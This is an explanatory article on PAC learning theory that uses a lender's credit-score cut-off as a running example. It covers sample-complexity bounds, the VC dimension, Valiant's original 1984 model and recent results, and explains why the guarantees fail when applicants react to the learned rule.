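# PAC learning and what survives of it when the data respond to the learned rule

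## What PAC learning promises

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for determining when a rule learned from labelled examples will also work on new cases. It belongs to computational learning theory, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much data and computing time learning requires. The framework grew out of a model that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). It guarantees that, with high probability ("probably"), the learned rule will make few mistakes ("approximately correct") on new cases from the same source as the examples. The same-source condition can fail when the cases are people who know the rule and react to it.

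### A lender and a cut-off

Take a lender that gives every loan applicant a whole-number score from 1 to 1,000. It wants a cut-off, so that it can approve everyone at or above that score and refuse the rest. For a few months it approved everybody, and it now has records of who repaid. (A real lender seldom has such records, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have paid.)

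An *instance* x is what the learner sees about one case, here the score. The *label* y is what the learner has to predict, which is 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who defaults. A *rule*, or hypothesis, assigns a label to every possible instance, and the *hypothesis class* H is the set of rules the learner considers. The lender's class has 1,000 rules, one for each cut-off from 1 to 1,000. The *target* f is the rule that gives the true labels. Suppose for now that a cut-off of 600 is perfect, so that everyone who scores 600 or more repays and everyone who scores below 600 defaults. This assumption is unrealistic for real borrowers and is dropped later.

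Applicants arrive according to some probability *distribution* D over scores, which the lender does not know. A *sample* is a set of m instances that come independently from D, each with its label. The *true error* of a rule h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh applicant from D:

err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x from D.

If the lender chooses a cut-off of 620 when the true one is 600, the rule's true error is the share of applicants who score between 600 and 619. Depending on D, that share could be close to 0% or close to 100%.

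### The definition

The accuracy parameter ε is the largest true error the lender will tolerate. The confidence parameter δ is the largest probability it will accept of learning a rule whose true error exceeds ε. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why a workable theory needs both. Learning a rule exactly may require seeing every rare case, so the theory has to allow some error. The learner may also, by bad luck, receive a sample that looks nothing like D, so no procedure can be certain to succeed.

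In the *realizable* form of the definition, the target belongs to the hypothesis class. A learner PAC-learns H if there is a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every target f in H, every distribution D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, the learner turns m(ε, δ) labelled examples into a rule h with

Pr[err(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The definition fixes the sample size before the target and distribution, so the same size must suffice for every target and distribution. The probability in the last line is over the draw of the sample. A lender with δ = 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of drawing a sample on which its procedure fails. The particular cut-off it learns is either good or bad, and the definition assigns no probability to that.

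Servedio's full definition also limits running time, since much of the field is about which classes a computer can learn *efficiently*. How many examples suffice is a separate question, and for a finite class the answer is short.

### Why 231 examples are enough

The lender may pick any cut-off that agrees with every record in its sample. At least one exists, because the target agrees with all of them. But a bad cut-off may also agree with all of them, and the lender could pick that one instead.

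A rule is bad if its true error exceeds ε. Any fixed bad rule labels a single random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it labels all m of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.

The class contains at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in it. By the union bound (the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities), the chance that *any* bad rule fits the whole sample is at most

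|H| (1 − ε)^m ≤ |H| e^(−εm),

where the second step uses the inequality 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε). The right-hand side is no larger than δ as soon as

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no bad rule fits the sample. In that case, the learner can pick any rule that fits.

For the lender, |H| = 1,000. Let ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Then ln 1,000 is about 6.91, ln 100 is about 4.61, and their sum divided by 0.05 is 230.3, so 231 records are enough. The number of rules enters only through its logarithm, so a million rules would need 369 records. The requirement grows faster with accuracy, and halving ε to 0.025 raises it to 461 for the original 1,000 rules. The formula does not depend on the distribution D.

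The bound is also loose, because the union bound adds the failure probabilities of all 1,000 cut-offs, even though cut-offs such as 640 and 641 fail on nearly the same samples. An argument specific to cut-offs gives a tighter bound. If the lender chooses the lowest score among the applicants who repaid, its cut-off can only be too high, and its error is the probability that an applicant's score falls between 600 and that cut-off. The error exceeds ε only if no example falls in the band of scores just above 600 that has probability ε, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. This is at most δ when m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε, so 93 records are enough instead of 231.

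In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues used the two-dimensional version of this argument to learn what counts as a "medium build" in men, represented as a rectangle of heights and weights. The learner outputs the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples, and (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples suffice, which is 480 at the lender's settings. The finite-class bound does not apply because there are infinitely many rectangles. The relevant measure of the class is its VC dimension rather than the number of rules it contains.

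### When no cut-off is perfect

Real applicants with high scores sometimes default. The *agnostic* form of the definition drops the assumption that any rule in the class is right, or even that the score determines the label. D becomes a distribution over pairs (x, y), so two applicants with the same score can turn out differently, and err(h) becomes the probability that h(x) ≠ y. Write OPT for the lowest true error that any rule in H achieves. The learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with

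err(h) ≤ OPT + ε.

The name "agnostic learning" comes from *Toward efficient agnostic learning* (1992) and refers to the fact that an algorithm's designers no longer assume nature has a simple explanation.

The natural method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which counts each rule's mistakes on the sample and chooses a rule with the fewest. In the realizable case this means choosing a rule that fits the sample perfectly. In the agnostic case ERM works if the sample is large enough that *every* rule's error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error. The chosen rule's sample error is no higher than that of the best rule in the class, and each rule's true error differs from its sample error by at most ε/2, so the chosen rule's true error exceeds the best rule's by at most ε.

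For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability) and the union bound give m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε². The lender therefore needs 9,765 records, against 231 before. The number is larger because one mistake is enough to reject a candidate only when a perfect rule exists. Without one, the lender has to estimate error frequencies closely enough to tell a cut-off that errs on 20% of applicants from one that errs on 25%.

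The agnostic guarantee is also weaker because it bounds the error only relative to the best rule in the class. If the best possible cut-off misjudges a fifth of all applicants, a tolerance of five percentage points guarantees the lender an error of at most 25%.

### Rules from outside the class

Both arguments assume that someone can find the rule that fits. A computer can try all 1,000 cut-offs, but for richer classes the search can be infeasible even when the data are plentiful. Servedio's example is the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can be learned from polynomially many examples if computing time is unlimited.

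One way around the difficulty is to use an *improper* learner, which may output any rule it can evaluate quickly, instead of a *proper* learner, which must output a rule from the hypothesis class. Suppose the lender now records n yes-or-no attributes for each applicant, and the true rule is to approve anyone who either has a steady job and no missed payments, or owns a home and has a guarantor. This rule is a 2-term DNF formula. By the distributive law, it is equivalent to a list of either-or conditions that must all hold (a steady job or a home, a steady job or a guarantor, and so on).

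Lists of that sort are easy to learn. The learner starts with every either-or condition on two attributes or their negations, of which there are at most (2n)², and deletes each one that some repaying applicant fails to meet. The remaining conditions form an accurate list, but there may be no two-alternative rule equivalent to it. If the learner had to output a two-alternative rule, no polynomial-time algorithm could succeed unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problems that almost no complexity theorist expects to hold.

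Kearns, Li and colleagues explain in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* that enlarging the class that contains the target makes learning harder, while enlarging the class of permitted answers makes it easier. When the same class serves both purposes, enlarging it has both effects, so a bigger class may be easier or harder to learn.

### What Valiant proposed in 1984

Valiant's 1984 paper, which is commonly credited with the definition above, defines a different model. The two models differ enough to change which classes are learnable.

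Valiant's learner has two sources of information. A routine named EXAMPLES returns only positive examples, drawn from a distribution over the positives. A routine named ORACLE answers membership queries, in which the learner chooses an instance and is told whether it is positive. The learner must run in polynomial time and output a rule from the class, which makes the learning proper. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the rule must classify no negative instance as positive and must miss at most a fraction 1/h of the positive distribution. The single parameter h sets both the error bound and the confidence, which now have separate parameters, ε and δ.

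In the lending example, the lender's files contain only repaid loans, the lender may ask whether an applicant with a given score would repay, and it must never approve someone who would default. The lender can meet these conditions without asking about any applicant by using the lowest score among the repaid loans as its cutoff.

Valiant proved that three classes of logical formulas are learnable in this sense. Formulas built from short either-or conditions need only EXAMPLES. Formulas that list alternative combinations of attributes, with no negations, need both EXAMPLES and ORACLE. Formulas that mention each variable only once need no random examples, but they do need oracles stronger than the basic one. Valiant also noted that cryptography limits what can be learned. If a code resists an attacker who can choose which messages to see encrypted, its encoding function cannot be learned efficiently,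 even though it is easy to compute.

Valiant remarks in the 1984 paper that one could also allow false positives, which would require a second distribution over the negative examples. Kearns and colleagues worked with this two-sided version, in which the learner can request either a random positive example or a random negative one. Blumer and colleagues, in an extended abstract of 1986 and a full paper of 1989, used a single distribution that produces positive and negative examples together, each with its label. This is the form used today. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, used the name "probably approximately correct identification", shortened to pac-identification, with separate parameters for accuracy and confidence. There were by then so many variants that Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1988), in *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability*, worked out conditions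 under which several of them make the same classes learnable.

### What the 1984 model can learn

Valiant's original model itself went without a full account until May 2026, when Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, characterized the learnable classes for every finite domain. They keep the positive examples, the membership queries and the ban on false positives. They drop the demands for a proper output and for polynomial running time, so their theorem concerns the amount of information a learner needs and leaves computing time aside. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d possible applicant profiles, and the learner may use a number of examples and queries polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ. (Without that limit it could simply ask about all 2^d profiles.)

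Their condition uses what they call an adaptive-query compression scheme. Let S be any set of positive examples that some rule in the class could have produced. A scheme for S is a plan of membership queries, where each query may depend on the earlier answers. Every rule in the class that agrees with all the answers must label all of S positive. A class is learnable in Valiant's model if and only if every such S has a scheme whose length is polynomial in d.

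Cut-offs are the simplest example. However many repaid loans S contains, one query about the lowest score among them is enough, because any cut-off that approves that score also approves every higher one.

One direction of the proof reuses the counting argument for finite classes. The learner collects a sample, runs the scheme on it, and approves only those profiles that *every* rule not yet ruled out approves. The target is one of these rules, so there are no false positives. The scheme guarantees that the output covers the sample. With at most q queries, there are at most 2^((d+1)(q+1)) possible outputs, few enough that a rule covering the sample also covers most future positives. The converse, that any successful learner yields a short scheme, is harder to prove.

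Hanneke and colleagues also place Valiant's model strictly between two others. Every class learnable in Valiant's sense is PAC-learnable as far as sample size goes, but the converse is false. The class that contains the rule "approve everyone" and, for each profile, the rule "approve everyone except this one" shows why. With 20 attributes there are 1,048,576 profiles and 1,048,577 rules, and by the finite-class bound 370 examples are enough for a PAC learner at the lender's settings. Valiant's learner needs far more, because a positive answer about one profile rules out only the rule that rejects it and reveals nothing about the other profiles. If the examples are spread evenly, the learner has to check nearly all of the million profiles before it can approve most of them without risking a false positive.

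Everything learnable from positive examples alone is also learnable in Valiant's model, but the reverse is false. Half-planes (the points on one side of a straight line) are an example, although they take the model beyond finite domains. They cannot be learned from positive examples alone, but they can be learned if the learner can also make queries. The learner draws the convex hull of its examples, which is the smallest convex polygon around them. At each corner of the hull, it extends the two edges that meet there and closes them off with a third line to form a triangle around all the examples. At least one of these triangles lies wholly inside the target. The learner can recognize it with three queries, one for each corner, because a half-plane that contains all three corners contains the whole triangle. Hanneke and colleagues extend the method to any number of dimensions with polynomially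 many queries, though their algorithm does not run in polynomial time. A full characterization for infinite domains is still an open problem.

Membership queries change which classes are learnable here, whereas they usually just make learning more efficient. I think the ban on false positives is the reason, because it requires the learner to have proof that an example is positive before labelling it so, while a PAC learner only needs a rule that is probably accurate.

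### Every distribution, as long as it stays the same

The PAC guarantee is called *distribution-free* because it holds for every distribution D, with a sample size that does not depend on D. The lender's 231 records are enough in a rich suburb or a poor one, and whether scores bunch around 600 or rarely come near it. But the error must be measured on the same D that the sample was drawn from. Kearns and colleagues assume nothing about the distribution "except that it is time-invariant". Servedio illustrates the need for this condition with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

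The same feature led Valiant to the philosophical conclusion that a learned rule has to agree with the truth only on natural inputs, the ones that D produces. This sensibly limits what the rule has to get right, as long as the natural inputs stay the same. It also means that a rule can meet the PAC standard and still be badly wrong about cases that were rare during training.

Suppose the lender chose 620, the true cut-off is 600, and 3% of the applicants in its original pool score between 600 and 619. The rule's true error is then 3%, within ε = 0.05. The next year the lender advertises to younger borrowers, and 30% of the new applicants fall in that band. The lender still uses 620 and people with any given score repay exactly as before, but the error is now 30%. This is consistent with the PAC guarantee, which covers only the original pool. The lender could have chosen not to advertise,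 but applicants who change their scores because they know the cut-off alter the pool in response to the learned rule itself.

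## Why learnability depends on the class of rules

The finite-class bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, but it is still large when every possible rule is allowed. There are 2^1,000 ways to assign "approve" or "refuse" to 1,000 scores. If the lender allows all of them, the bound is 13,956 records at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, compared with 231 for cut-offs. That is about fourteen records per score, so the lender would mostly be looking up what happened to earlier applicants with the same score. If scores can be any real number, or if the lender records so many attributes that no two applicants match, this lookup fails and no number of records is enough.

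### No learner succeeds with every rule allowed

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove this as the no-free-lunch theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning*. For any learner and any sample size m, if there are more than 2m possible instances, then there are a target f and a distribution D for which the learner has probability at least 1/7 of outputting a rule with error at least 1/8.

The proof uses a distribution D that is uniform over 2m instances. These instances have 2^(2m) possible labelings, and any of them could be the target. A sample of m examples contains at most m distinct instances, so at least m remain unseen. For any unseen instance v, the labelings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at v. Both labelings in a pair give the learner the same sample, so it outputs the same rule for both, and that rule is wrong at v for exactly one of them. Averaged over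 all labelings, the learner is therefore wrong at v half the time. The unseen instances carry at least half of the probability, so its average error is at least 1/4.

Some labeling must be at least as bad as the average, so some target has an expected error of at least 1/4. For that target, the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise its average would be less than (6/7)(1/8) + 1/7 = 1/4. Hirata (2026) formalized the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* so that a computer can check each step.

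The hard target f depends on the learner. Another learner that always outputs f, whatever the data, makes no errors on it. The theorem excludes a learner that needs no prior assumption about the target, and in the PAC framework the hypothesis class expresses that assumption. The lower bound on the error rises with the number of instances. If there are at least km of them, some target gives an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), which is 45% for k = 10, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

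### Shattering and the VC dimension

The proof uses only one property of the class of all rules, that it produces every labeling of some set of 2m points. A class H *shatters* a set of n points if its rules produce all 2^n labelings of the set. If H shatters a set of 2m points, the same proof works with a target rule in H, so m examples are too few to learn H.

The *VC dimension* of H is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. The initials stand for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Proving that the dimension is d requires finding one set of d points that H shatters and showing that H shatters no set of d + 1 points.

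Cut-offs have VC dimension 1 because a single score can be approved or refused, depending on the cut-off, but no cut-off approves the lower of two scores and refuses the higher. This holds for both the lender's 1,000 cut-offs and the infinitely many cut-offs on the real line.

Intervals have VC dimension 2. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose score falls within some band. Given any two different scores, a band can contain both, either one alone, or neither. But with three different scores, no band can contain the lowest and highest without also containing the middle one.

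Half-planes have VC dimension 3. Here the lender plots income against savings and approves everyone on one side of a straight line. If three points are not all on one line, a straight line can separate any subset of them from the rest. Four points always have a labeling that no half-plane produces. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others (or on its edge), every half-plane that contains those three also contains it. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no half-plane can contain two opposite corners and exclude the other two, because it would have to both contain and exclude the point where the diagonals cross. Blumer and colleagues give n + 1 as the VC dimension of half-spaces in n dimensions.

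The class of all subsets of the line shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite. The class of finite unions of intervals also has infinite VC dimension, even though it looks much simpler. A union of s intervals can pick out any subset of 2s points, and the class puts no limit on s.

In the first three examples the dimension is close to the number of parameters that describe a rule, but this isn't true in general. The rules that approve x when sin(θx) is positive have only one parameter, θ, yet they shatter the first n of the points 1, 2, 4, 8, ... for every n. If θ/2π is written as a binary fraction, each doubling of x shifts the digits one place to the left, and the sine is positive when the first digit after the point is 0 and negative when it is 1. (An extra 1 at the end of the fraction avoids a sine of exactly zero.) The sign at each point is therefore determined by a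 different digit of θ/2π, and the digits can be chosen freely.

The VC dimension depends only on the rules and the instances, not on the distribution D. But when applicants change their scores in response to a rule, the class can produce a different set of labelings of the original scores. These labelings form an induced class with its own VC dimension.

### Counting labelings instead of rules

The *growth function* τ(m) is the largest number of different labelings that H produces on any m points. For cut-offs on the real line, τ(m) = m + 1, because the labeling depends only on how many of the points lie below the cut-off. There are infinitely many cut-offs, but they label a given sample of m points in at most m + 1 ways.

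As long as m is at most the VC dimension d, the growth function equals 2^m. Sauer's lemma, which Shelah and Perles also proved independently, limits what happens afterwards:

τ(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d),

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For m > d + 1 the sum is at most (em/d)^d, a polynomial in m. A class of VC dimension 3 produces at most 166,751 labelings of 100 points, out of about 10^30 conceivable ones.

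The proof uses induction on the size of C to establish a slightly stronger statement, that on any set C the number of labelings is at most the number of subsets of C that H shatters, counting the empty set. If we remove one point c from C, each labeling of the remaining points extends to c in one way or in two. The number of labelings of C is therefore the number of labelings of the remaining points plus the number of those that extend in both ways. By induction, the first number is at most the number of shattered subsets without c. Also by induction, the second is at most the number of subsets B shattered by the labelings that extend in both ways. For each such B, H shatters B together with c, so the second number is at most the number of shattered subsets containing c. Adding the two bounds proves the statement. The lemma follows because H shatters no set of more than d points.

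Replacing |H| by this count in the finite-class proof takes one more idea, because a rule's true error depends on the whole distribution and the growth function only concerns finite sets. Imagine a second sample of m examples that the learner never sees. If a rule fits the first sample perfectly but has a true error above ε, it will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second. Only the 2m points of the two samples now matter, and H labels them in at most τ(2m) ways. Fix one of these labelings, with at least εm/2 mistakes, and deal the points at random into the two samples. The probability that every mistake lands in the second sample is at most 2^(−εm/2), as if each mistake were a coin toss that had to come up heads. By the union bound over labelings, the probability that any bad rule fits the first sample is at most

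2 τ(2m) 2^(−εm/2).

The finite-class proof had |H| e^(−εm) here. When d is finite, τ(2m) grows polynomially while the other factor shrinks exponentially, so the product falls below any δ once m is large enough.

For cut-offs on the real line, τ(2m) = 2m + 1, and at the lender's settings 726 records are enough. Blumer and colleagues also derive a formula that uses only the VC dimension, under which a sample of

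max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

suffices for any learner that outputs a rule in H consistent with the sample. It gives 1,284 records for cut-offs and 3,851 for half-planes. These figures are generous. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's direct argument for cut-offs shows that 106 records are enough, whichever consistent cut-off the lender picks.

Using the VC dimension instead of counting rules reduces the sample size most for rich finite classes. Suppose the lender has 20 yes-or-no attributes and approves an applicant when a weighted sum of them passes a threshold. Different weights give between 2^190 and 2^400 different rules, but the VC dimension is at most 21. With n attributes, the sample size grows like n² when calculated by counting rules and like n when calculated from the VC dimension.

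### Learnable exactly when the VC dimension is finite

Together the two arguments prove the central theorem, that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, H shatters a set of 2m points for every m, so by the no-free-lunch argument no learner can succeed with m examples on every target and distribution. If it is finite, the double-sample argument gives a sample size that is enough for every target and distribution. Blumer and colleagues proved the theorem for the PAC model, building on Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work, under a measurability condition that ordinary classes meet.

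In the agnostic case, the earlier argument for ERM relied on *uniform convergence*, which means that for every ε and δ some sample size guarantees, whatever D is, that with probability at least 1 − δ the sample error of every rule in H lies within ε of its true error. A version of the double-sample argument that compares error rates on the two samples shows that every class of finite VC dimension has this property. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David put the results together as the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, in which the following conditions are equivalent:

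- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has uniform convergence.
- H is PAC learnable in the realizable case.
- H is PAC learnable in the agnostic case.
- ERM learns H, in either case.

So dropping the assumption of a perfect rule requires more examples but never makes a learnable class unlearnable. The equivalence is specific to problems much like this one, where labels are yes-or-no and error is measured by counting mistakes. In some other learning problems, a class can be learnable without uniform convergence.

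A class with infinite VC dimension can sometimes still be learned if the sample size may depend on the target rule. PAC learning requires a single sample size that works for every target in the class, and no such size exists for finite unions of intervals. But Blumer and colleagues describe a simple procedure for learning these unions, which sorts the sample by score and draws one interval around each unbroken run of repaid loans. If the true rule consists of three bands, 7,702 records are enough at the lender's settings, and the requirement grows in proportion to the number of bands. The lender therefore can't fix the sample size in advance without knowing a limit on the number of bands.

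### How many examples each learner needs

The VC dimension also determines, up to constant factors, how many examples the best learner needs.

| Case | Learner | Order of the number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | Best possible, generally improper | (d + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Realizable | ERM, worst case over classes | (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Agnostic | ERM, which is also best possible | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

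The log(1/δ)/ε term comes from rare cases. Suppose 95% of applicants score 800 and the other 5% score 610. If the sample contains only 800s, no learner can determine whether people with 610 repay. Blumer and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound, which shows that 87 records are too few for any learner at the lender's settings. The earlier learner, which picks the lowest score among people who repaid, needs 93, so it is nearly the best possible.

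Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that, for larger d, d/ε examples are also necessary, up to a constant. A hard distribution puts most of its probability on one point of a shattered set and spreads the rest, a small multiple of ε, over the other points. The learner must see a good share of these rare points, but each example is one of them only with probability of order ε.

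ERM can need more examples because it may choose any rule that fits the data. Consider the earlier class, which contains "approve everyone" and, for each profile, "approve everyone except this one". Its VC dimension is 1, since no rule refuses two profiles. Suppose there are 19 equally likely profiles and everybody repays. Refusing one profile then gives an error of 5.3%, above ε = 0.05. If any profile is missing from the sample, the rule that refuses it fits the data, and ERM may pick it. To be 99% sure that all 19 profiles appear, the lender needs 140 records. A learner that approves everyone until it sees a default needs 86. As ε shrinks and the number of profiles grows to match, waiting for every profile takes on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) examples.

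The learner that needs 86 records is itself an ERM learner that chooses well among the rules that fit. In other classes no such choice exists, and every proper learner needs the extra logarithm. For decades it was not known whether an improper learner could avoid the logarithm for every class. Steve Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) showed that one can, by taking a majority vote among many ERM rules, each trained on a carefully selected part of the data.

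A much simpler voting method is enough. It splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains one consistent rule on each, and follows the majority. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, showed that its average error is optimal and conjectured that its full PAC guarantee is too. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture. The majority is wrong on an instance only if at least two of the three rules are wrong there. The blocks are independent, and the core of the proof shows that the regions where two such rules are wrong rarely overlap much.

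"Optimal" here refers only to the rate. The constant in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem is 10 million, so the lender would need about 1.1 billion records for its guarantee to apply, while the 1989 formula requires 1,284 and covers plain ERM. The constant probably reflects the proof technique more than the learner, but the theorem still gives a lender with a few thousand records no reason to switch from ERM.

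For some classes, ERM also avoids the full logarithmic penalty. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) bounds ERM's sample size directly from the growth function τ(m). If τ(m) is at most a constant times m^k, k replaces d in front of the logarithm, which helps whenever Sauer's lemma overstates the number of labelings.

### Between realizable and agnostic

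The jump from 1/ε to 1/ε² is a worst case too, since the agnostic bound has to cover problems in which even the best rule is often wrong. When OPT, the error of the best rule in the class, is small but not zero, the requirement lies in between. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed an improper learner whose error exceeds OPT by at most a constant times

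√(OPT · (d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m,

which matches the known lower bound for every value of OPT. The learner does not need to know OPT. Leaving out constants, an excess error of one percentage point takes 200(d + log(1/δ)) examples if the best rule errs on 1% of cases and 2,100(d + log(1/δ)) if it errs on 20%. The standard agnostic formula gives 10,000(d + log(1/δ)) for both.

ERM does not quite reach this rate. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy proved in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) that on some classes every proper learner, including ERM, has an excess error larger by a factor of √log(1/OPT). So the table's statement that ERM is best possible in the agnostic case holds only if we treat OPT as a constant.

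Fewer examples can also be enough when the instance determines the label, so that two applicants with the same record always have the same outcome, even though no rule in H is perfect. The learner can then memorize the labels it has seen and use ERM for the rest. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) showed in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that the benefit depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of instances on which two of its rules disagree. For fixed d and δ, K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The lender's 1,000 cut-offs have a diameter of 999, so the number of examples needed grows like 10/ε. Cut-offs on the real line have infinite diameter, and the 1/ε² rate remains for them because most scores never recur, so memorizing their labels doesn't help.

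All of these rates are for the worst-case distribution. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) describes earlier experiments and theory showing that, on a fixed distribution, the error can fall much faster as data accumulate, in some settings exponentially fast. But to rely on a faster rate, a lender has to know something about its applicants that the PAC guarantee does not require.

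### Computing time and the best rule in the class

The choice of class affects the number of examples and the computing time needed for learning, and the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves. Of these, the VC dimension determines only the number of examples.

Blumer and colleagues show that a family of classes, one for each number of attributes n, has a computationally efficient proper learner exactly when its VC dimension grows at most polynomially in n and a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can find a consistent rule whenever one exists. The second condition is necessary because such a learner can be used to find a consistent rule. When its examples are drawn at random from a list of m records and ε is set to 1/(m + 1), a rule that is wrong about even one record has an error of at least 1/m. This exceeds ε, so any rule within the tolerance must fit every record.

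For half-spaces, the search is a linear programming problem, solvable in time polynomial in the number of digits of the data. Blumer and colleagues left open whether half-spaces are still efficiently learnable if each arithmetic operation counts as one step, however long the numbers are. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI has since found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of steps does not depend on the length of the numbers. Combined with the 1989 reduction, this algorithm shows that half-spaces are still efficiently learnable when steps are counted this way.

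A moderate number of examples is enough to learn a union of two half-spaces, because the VC dimension of the class grows polynomially with n. But deciding whether any such union fits a given sample is NP-complete, so an efficient proper learner would imply RP = NP. Majority-of-three does not avoid this difficulty, because it has to find three consistent rules before it can vote. An improper learner may avoid it by searching a larger and more convenient class, as in the earlier example of two-alternative rules.

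A class of rules with a lower best error generally needs more examples to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the error of an ERM rule into OPT, which they call the approximation error, and the remainder, the estimation error. Suppose many applicants with very high scores default, so the best cut-off misjudges 12% of applicants and the best band 7%. Replacing cut-offs with bands raises the VC dimension from 1 to 2, which increases the number of records needed for a given estimation error. Bands are clearly better when the lender has plenty of records, but cut-offs may be better when it has very few. More data shrink only the estimation error, so a lender that keeps to cut-offs will misjudge at least 12% of its applicants even with a million records.

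A sample-size formula can't show in advance which class has a low OPT, because that depends on D. The lender has to rely on what it knows about borrowers, whose behaviour may change once they learn the rule.

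## Which assumptions fail when the data respond

The proof that 231 records are enough for the lender makes six assumptions about the data. When applicants react to the cut-off, some of these assumptions fail, and which ones fail depends on what the applicants do.

### Where the proof uses each assumption

The proof starts from the fact that a rule whose true error exceeds ε labels a random record correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. This treats the rule's success rate on the training records and its success rate on future applicants as the same number, which requires four assumptions. The records and the future applicants must come from *one distribution*. The lender must see *true features*, so that a score of 620 on a new application means what it meant in the records. Cases must have *fixed labels*, so that whether someone repays does not depend on the lender's decision. Finally,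 the lender needs *honest records*. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* calls such a supply of examples an "errorless source". If the lender uses the lowest score among people who repaid as its cutoff, one invented repayment at a score of 300 makes it approve everyone from 300 upwards.

The next step raises 1 − ε to the power m, which requires *independent draws*. Seldin (2025), *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, includes an exercise to construct identically distributed records whose average never approaches the true rate. One solution is to toss a fair coin once and copy the result into every record. Each record has a 50% chance of being heads, but the sample is always 0% or 100% heads. If the lender's 231 records were all copies of one random applicant's file, a rule with an error of 10% would fit every one of them with probability 90%. With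 independent records, the probability is about 3 in 100 billion. Loans to workers at a single factory come close to the copied case, since a closure could make them all default together.

The union bound then adds up the failure probabilities of all the rules, which requires no further assumptions about the data. Seldin explains that if a rule is fixed in advance, any new case could just as well have been one of the records, so the rule's sample error is an unbiased estimate of its true error. This no longer holds for the rule that ERM picks, because ERM uses the sample to choose it. The union bound covers every rule that ERM might pick, so the lender can look at the sample before choosing one.

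The sixth assumption, that the distribution is *unaffected by the rule*, matters once the lender puts its cut-off to use. The proof shows that, with high probability, no rule with an error above ε *on D* fits the sample. This applies to next year's applicants only if they still come from D after the lender announces its cut-off. The union bound covers a rule chosen from the sample, but no step of the proof covers a distribution that changes in response to that rule. Seldin therefore warns that the guarantees do not apply when deploying an algorithm changes its environment. For example, a model may correctly predict congestion on a network link from past data, but the predictions become wrong if the operator uses them to reroute traffic.

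The agnostic proof relies on the same assumption again when it compares the learned rule with the best rule in the class, since both rules' errors are measured on D. If each cut-off produces its own pool of applicants, the lender can't rank the cut-offs by counting their mistakes on one set of records.

### What "for every distribution" covers

The PAC guarantee holds for every distribution D, but the definition fixes D before the learner picks a rule. The guarantee therefore does not cover a new distribution that applicants produce by reacting to the rule. In Valiant's 1984 paper, the distribution is "determined arbitrarily by nature", before any learning takes place.

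The guarantee holds even if an opponent who knows the lender's learning procedure and sample size chooses D, as long as the opponent chooses before the lender draws its sample. If the true cut-off is 600 and the lender has already announced 620, an opponent can cause an error of 100% by sending only applicants with scores from 600 to 619.

Applying the theorem to the new distribution doesn't help either. It would show that 231 records from the new pool are enough to learn a good cut-off for that pool, but the lender's records come from the old pool. If the lender collected new records and announced a new cut-off, applicants could react to that one too.

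The sample still estimates the error on the old distribution as well as it did before, but the lender now needs to know the error on a different distribution.

### How this differs from ordinary distribution shift

New cases also differ from the training records in ordinary distribution shift. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains why no method can handle every such shift. The inputs could keep the same distribution while all the labels flip, and a learner that sees only unlabelled new cases could not detect the change. Guarantees therefore need an assumption that connects the old distribution to the new one.

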